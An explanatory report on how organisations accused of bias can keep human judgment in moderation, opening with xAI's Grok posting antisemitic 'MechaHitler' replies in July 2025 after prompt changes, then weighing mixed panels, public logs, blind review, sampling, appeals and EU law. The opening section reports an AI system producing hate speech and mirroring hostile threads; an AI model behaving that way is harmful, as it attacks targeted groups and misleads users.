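### Grok in July 2025

xAI had a serious failure when it tried to remove what Elon Musk saw as bias from Grok. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false, complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. The motive for what followed is therefore well documented.

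In an update to Grok's published system prompt around 6 July, xAI instructed the chatbot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

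In an apology on 12 July, xAI gave a different cause. It said a change to the software around Grok had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, be engaging and reply like a human. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions and found the lines that made Grok copy the hatred already in a thread when it should have refused.

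This account of the worst posts is believable because it explains why Grok was most extreme in conversations with extremists, and the timing fits. But xAI was investigating itself, and outsiders could not repeat its experiments with the same software. Its explanation also cleared the two instructions it had added on purpose, though they may have contributed. Over the weekend before the old lines came back, Grok had already given a user an answer about Jewish executives dominating Hollywood and pushing progressive ideas. An instruction to distrust the media removes one source of correction, and a model cannot reliably tell when an offensive claim is "well substantiated".

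Whichever instructions caused Grok's replies, the public saw them because xAI did too little checking. xAI put the instructions into use without finding out how Grok would behave in a hostile thread, which a few people trying to provoke it for an hour would probably have discovered. The company then left the change running for most of a day, on a service that published Grok's replies without anyone approving them first.

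xAI had promised better checks only two months earlier. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had got around its review process. It promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and that it would publish its system prompts. The July failure came through a change to surrounding code, so a rule about reviewing the prompt might not have caught it. After July, xAI said it had removed the old code, rebuilt the system and would publish the new prompt. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. These were mostly technical repairs, and the apology did not say who would have to test or approve the next change.

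Trump signed the order on woke AI 15 days after the posts. The order lets a supplier show its neutrality by disclosing a system prompt. But if xAI's account is right, the prompt it had published that week did not contain the lines that caused the posts.

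## Which designs keep human judgment and can still answer a charge of bias?

An organisation accused of bias can keep human judgment if it changes who makes the decisions, what they know at the time, or who checks the decisions afterwards. The right change depends on the accusation. Careful records, for example, will do little to satisfy a critic who thinks the reviewers all vote the same way.

| Design | How it works | Accusation it suits | Main cost |
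|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | People from opposing camps judge the same item. | The reviewers all come from one side. | Each item takes several people's time. |
| Recorded reasons | Reviewers write down why they decided as they did, and the company publishes a log. | The company hides what it does. | Writing takes time and can expose private matters. |
| Blind review | Reviewers see a post but not who wrote it. | Reviewers go easy on their own side. | Reviewers lose context. |
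| Random re-checking | Experts judge a sample of automated decisions afresh. | Nobody notices the machine's mistakes. | Rare faults need extra samples. |
| Independent appeal | Outsiders can reverse a decision. | The company judges its own case. | Appeals are slow and reach few cases. |

### Politically mixed panels

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people could stand in for fact-checkers if neither party dominated the group. The study used 207 articles from a set Facebook had selected, mainly because they looked likely to be false, dealt with civic or health topics, or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

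The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49% of the articles and three different verdicts for 9%. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0.56 on political articles. Groups of eight laypeople, balanced between the parties and told who had published each article, reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. Groups of 22 reached 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. Even so, the laypeople did very well for untrained people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten of their ratings cost about 90 cents.

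A politically balanced panel of raters helps because partisan mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an article deserves 4 out of 7 for accuracy. Five raters who like its politics give it 5, and five who dislike them give it 3, so the average is 4. Ten raters from the first camp would have given it 5. Mistakes that both camps share do not cancel, and Allen and colleagues warn that a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority.

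Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, but groups made up only of Democrats did not do significantly better than mixed ones. A company therefore gives up little accuracy by including the people most likely to complain. It can also answer critics who call fact-checkers biased by pointing out that a balanced group ranked the articles in much the same order without being paid to agree with them. This answer is incomplete because the correlation would have been identical if the fact-checkers had rated every article one point lower, so it doesn't show whether the two groups draw the line between true and false in the same place.

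Mixed groups are still often wrong. When groups of 26 sorted articles into true and not true, they matched the fact-checkers' majority about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% when they were not. The researchers could not check how Facebook had selected the articles. Participants also rated the articles they were given, while Community Notes contributors choose what to assess, which makes organised manipulation easier. But *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research on such crowds and reached a conclusion similar to the experiment's.

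Opponents can also argue until they agree on a text, as Wikipedia's editors do. Shi and colleagues (2019), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, estimated editors' politics from whether they mostly worked on liberal or conservative articles. The researchers used a program that looked only at an article's content to grade its quality on six levels, from "stub" to "featured article". They found that teams mixing committed people from both sides produced better articles than politically uniform teams, after allowing for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. The effect was strongest on political subjects but also appeared in science.

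Nobody assigned these editors to their teams, so articles that attract both camps may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The grades also measured quality in general, and a well-structured article can still be slanted. The proposed explanation is still believable, because mixed teams argued longer on the discussion pages, and an editor who expects an opponent to check every sentence has a reason to find a good source.

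A politically mixed team may also protect a project from takeover. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias. On the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators imposed a far-right slant for years and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition largely escaped this, and the study links its resilience partly to political divisions among its editors.

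A company that wants mixed panels has to find out its reviewers' politics, which many would rather keep private and which European data protection law treats as sensitive information. It must also decide which division to balance, since equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not help in a dispute about caste in India.

### Recorded reasons and public logs

Facebook's best evidence in the Trending Topics dispute came from its records of curators' decisions, but the company examined them itself and published no rates. If Facebook had kept a public log with a reason for each rejection, Senator Thune's staff could have counted the decisions themselves.

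The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires something like this. The law firm Hannes Snellman reprints the relevant rules in *Chapter III*. A platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on and whether it used automation. It must also send its reasons to the European Commission's public database, so outsiders can see how much moderation is fully automated.

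The database is much better for counting decisions than for judging them, because it does not include the posts. An outsider can see that a platform removed something as hate speech but cannot tell whether it was hate speech. Standard reasons chosen from a menu add little information. For the comment calling the protest marchers rats, a useful entry would be "the user is quoting a bystander and objects to the insult". Another reviewer could check that reason and correct it if it was wrong.

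If reviewers take 30 seconds to log the reasons for each decision, a million decisions need more than 8,000 hours of writing. It makes more sense to require written reasons for appeals, account suspensions and posts about candidates. A log also doesn't equalise the totals for each side, and may make the gap more visible, but it lets critics compare similar posts from both sides and see whether reviewers applied the same rule. The people who write the reasons may need anonymity, since partisans could otherwise use the log to find someone to harass.

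### Hiding the speaker's side

A reviewer who doesn't know which party posted a claim can't favour that party on purpose. For a political post, blind review would mean hiding the poster's name, profile picture, follower count and any party slogans in the biography.

The experiment by Allen and colleagues gives some idea of how much accuracy a panel would lose by not seeing the source, because half the participants did not see who had published the articles. The correlation between their ratings and the fact-checkers' was only 0.03 to 0.06 lower, and groups needed 12 people instead of 8 to come close to the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. This evidence is indirect, since the participants were rating news and not enforcing rules, but it suggests that a panel can do without the source if it has a few more members.

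Hiding follower counts from reviewers would address another complaint. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment to the Oversight Board from CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, objects to inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly post hateful material. Reviewers would have no reason to be lenient with a large account if they could not see its size.

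But CyberWell also shows how much can depend on context. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned with "6 million" and a picture of a juice box, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The video makes the meaning plain, but a reviewer who saw only the caption might pass it. Blind review can remove the same kind of clue, because a user's earlier posts may be the only sign that an innocent-looking phrase is a code. In the protest example, knowing that the commenter had joined the march would help a reviewer recognise the quotation.

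A company could split the decision in two. The reviewer would first judge the post without seeing the author's details and record a verdict, then see the details and explain any change. If reviewers kept changing their verdicts in favour of one party, the records would show it. Blinding will still fail when the post makes the speaker obvious, as a video of a presidential candidate talking to the camera usually does.

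### How many decisions to re-check

People cannot review every automated decision on a large service, but they can check a sample. In Verfassungsblog, Griffin and Stallman argue that policy experts should examine statistically representative samples and give detailed feedback to those who run the system. They think a smaller group of well-trained and well-paid reviewers would achieve more this way than a large number of hurried ones.

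Suppose a system makes 100,000 removals and 1% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. Experts who re-check 500 at random will find about five errors, though chance could easily make it two or nine. If they find exactly five, they can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 0.3% and 2.3%. Just 500 reviews can therefore give a useful answer to someone who claims that a fifth of all removals are mistakes.

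A low overall rate can still hide a serious fault that affects a small group. If N is the number of removals, n is the number the experts re-check and m is the number with a particular fault, then

chance that the check misses the fault completely ≈ (1 − n/N)^m.

Suppose that the 1,000 errors include 200 in one minority language and 20 that hit a single election campaign.

| Where the errors are | Number of errors | Expected in a random check of 500 | Chance of finding none |
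|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 1,000 | 5 | Under 1% |
| One language | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| One campaign | 20 | 0.1 | 90% |

Even if the experts find an error in the minority language, it will look like one mistake among five. If the system removed only 500 posts in that language, 40% of those removals would be wrong, and a separate sample of 100 would turn up about 40 errors, making the problem obvious. For the campaign, the experts should read every removal, because with random sampling they would need to re-check about 14,000 posts to have a 95% chance of catching even one of its 20 errors.

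Someone therefore has to decide in advance which groups get a targeted sample. Languages with few speakers on the staff are an obvious choice, and so are candidates during an election. In Brazil, Meta promised that a person would review any restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, which was a targeted check of every case in one small group. The Digital Services Act pushes the largest platforms toward targeted sampling by making them report the accuracy of their automated systems separately for each official EU language.

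A sample of removals cannot reveal the violations that a system left up. To find those, the experts need a second sample, preferably with many posts that scored just below the removal threshold, since a random sample of everything on the service would consist mostly of posts that break no rules. They should also judge each post before they see the system's decision, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

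### The Oversight Board and other outside appeals

None of these designs helps with a critic who distrusts the whole company, because the company still picks the panel and the sample. Such a critic needs the final decision to come from outside the company. Facebook published the Oversight Board's charter in September 2019, after Mark Zuckerberg called for a kind of supreme court for disputed posts. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reports that users would appeal to the company first and then to the Board, whose decisions would bind Facebook even if Zuckerberg disagreed with them.

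The Board has used this independence in politically risky cases. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it objected to the suspension being indefinite, because Facebook's rules included no such penalty, and told the company to choose a proper one. Neither Trump's supporters nor his opponents got everything they wanted, and both could read the Board's full reasons.

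The Board's rulings bind Meta only on the particular post or account in a case. Meta can decline the Board's broader recommendations, as it partly did with the advice on Community Notes. The Board also hears only a tiny share of disputes, and Meta funds it through a trust and provides much of its information. Griffin and Stallman point to research suggesting that a platform has plenty of room to limit the effect of outside rulings, even when it cannot choose which decisions are reviewed.

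Oversight can also be too slow. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports on the Board's criticism of Meta on 20 October 2026. By then Meta had blamed technical faults and restored the No Kings account, so the Board had no suspension left to reverse. The Board had already identified the underlying problem in June, when it said that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process in Meta's handling of disabled accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026).

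In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Board member Suzanne Nossel considers what the Board's experience implies for independent oversight of advanced AI. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Meta has accepted this kind of constraint over individual posts, but not over the design of the systems that now make most of the decisions.

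European users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, though that body cannot force the platform to comply. Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* discusses early results from one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. Some rulings went against platforms because the original decision was wrong. Others did so because the platform never supplied the post, and outside reviewers can exercise little judgment about a post they can't see.

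### What European law requires

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, which Hannes Snellman reprints, bars platforms from leaving users' complaints entirely to machines. It does not stop a machine from making the original decision alone. Griffin and Stallman think people need only supervise the complaint system as a whole. They base this partly on an explanatory passage in the act, which makes complaint "systems" subject to human review and does not mention individual complaints.

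Their interpretation makes sense for minor decisions such as hiding a comment. They do not extend it to the loss of an entire account, where they think users should generally be able to discuss the case with a person who reads more than a summary.

The European Commission has recently forced some improvements at Meta. According to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta's promises on complaints became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and the company has four months to carry them out. The main change to appeals, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), is that users who challenge a removal will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. The commenter in the protest example could then tell the reviewer that the insult was a quotation. Ströbele Romero's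 *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) calls the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what a human overseer must be able to do, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, interpret their results, overrule them and stop them. Suppliers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

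An amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 delayed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Annex III does not list content moderation, so Article 14 will have little effect on moderation decisions at Meta or X. But it would apply to a company that answered a charge of discrimination by letting an algorithm screen job applicants.

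### When the human changes nothing

All of this assumes that people can correct the machines they supervise. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some forbade decisions by a machine alone, others required that a person be able to overrule it, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policies relied on an ability to oversee machines that, according to the available evidence, people mostly lack. People tend to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, and when they reject it, they are often mistaken.

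Green's second criticism is that such policies can be worse than having no human overseer. An agency that can't defend a flawed algorithm on its merits can still win approval by promising that a person will make the final decision. If the algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the result, who may have had a few seconds for the case and no practical way to question the result. The public gets a false sense of security, and nobody has to fix the algorithm.

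Newer experiments support the point about blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a worker more responsible when the teammate is an AI. Minimal human review was enough to close the fairness gap that Chen and colleagues measured. A company accused of bias could take advantage of both effects by saying that its machine has no politics and that a person checked the result. Both statements could be true even if nobody exercised any judgment.

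Poor review can also add errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 automated removals are wrong and that hurried reviewers look at all 1,000 with the machine's verdict on the screen. They reverse 20 of the wrong removals, but they also reverse 3% of the 900 correct ones, which is 27. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 107. In general, review reduces errors only if

c / w > (1 − e) / e,

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers must be more than 9 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

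Routine human approval therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve. But by the same formula, human review is easier to justify in cases where decisions are often wrong. In the minority language where 40% of removals were wrong, reviewers would need to be only 1.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one, which a competent speaker should manage easily.

Green's objection is very strong against a person who approves a machine's decisions one after another. It is weaker against a mixed panel, or against experts who judge a sample without seeing the machine's verdict, because those experts have no verdict to defer to. Green also does not want to leave everything to machines. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review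 the plan before the agency goes ahead.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers first need enough time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's remark that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A company with a fixed budget can give each case more time by reviewing fewer of them, which is another argument for reviewing samples. It should also avoid judging reviewers by how many cases they close, since agreeing with the machine is the quickest way to close a case.

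Reviewers also need information that the machine may not have used, including the surrounding conversation, the user's explanation, and advice from somebody who knows the dialect or the local politics. Griffin and Stallman add that reviewers should be able to see what triggered the automated decision. A reviewer could hardly have judged whether the suspension of No Kings was right without knowing whether frequent posting or an automated tool had triggered it.

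The other conditions are useless unless reviewers have the authority to overrule the machine. The engineers who accepted the false Megyn Kelly story for Trending Topics had no authority to reject an unreliable source. Reviewers can also have this authority formally but lose it in practice. Few will reverse the machine if doing so requires writing a page while agreeing takes one click, or if managers treat every reversal of a decision against one party as a sign of bias.

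The last condition is that corrections feed back into the system, so that each one changes more than a single case. A reviewer wrongly added the Colombian cartoon to Meta's bank of forbidden images. Nearly all the users who appealed won, but no one took the cartoon out of the bank until the Oversight Board became involved. Griffin and Stallman give the example of a system that mistakes news reports about terrorism for recruitment propaganda. A reviewer who spots the mistake should be able to note what distinguishes the two, and engineers should use those notes to retrain the system.

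Reviewers need feedback on their own work as well. A company can slip posts with known answers into their queue, attach false machine verdicts to some of them, and measure how often reviewers correct the false verdicts (c in the formula) and how often they reverse sound ones (w). If the company separates the results by party and by language, it can show a critic whether its reviewers catch mistakes against both sides equally well.
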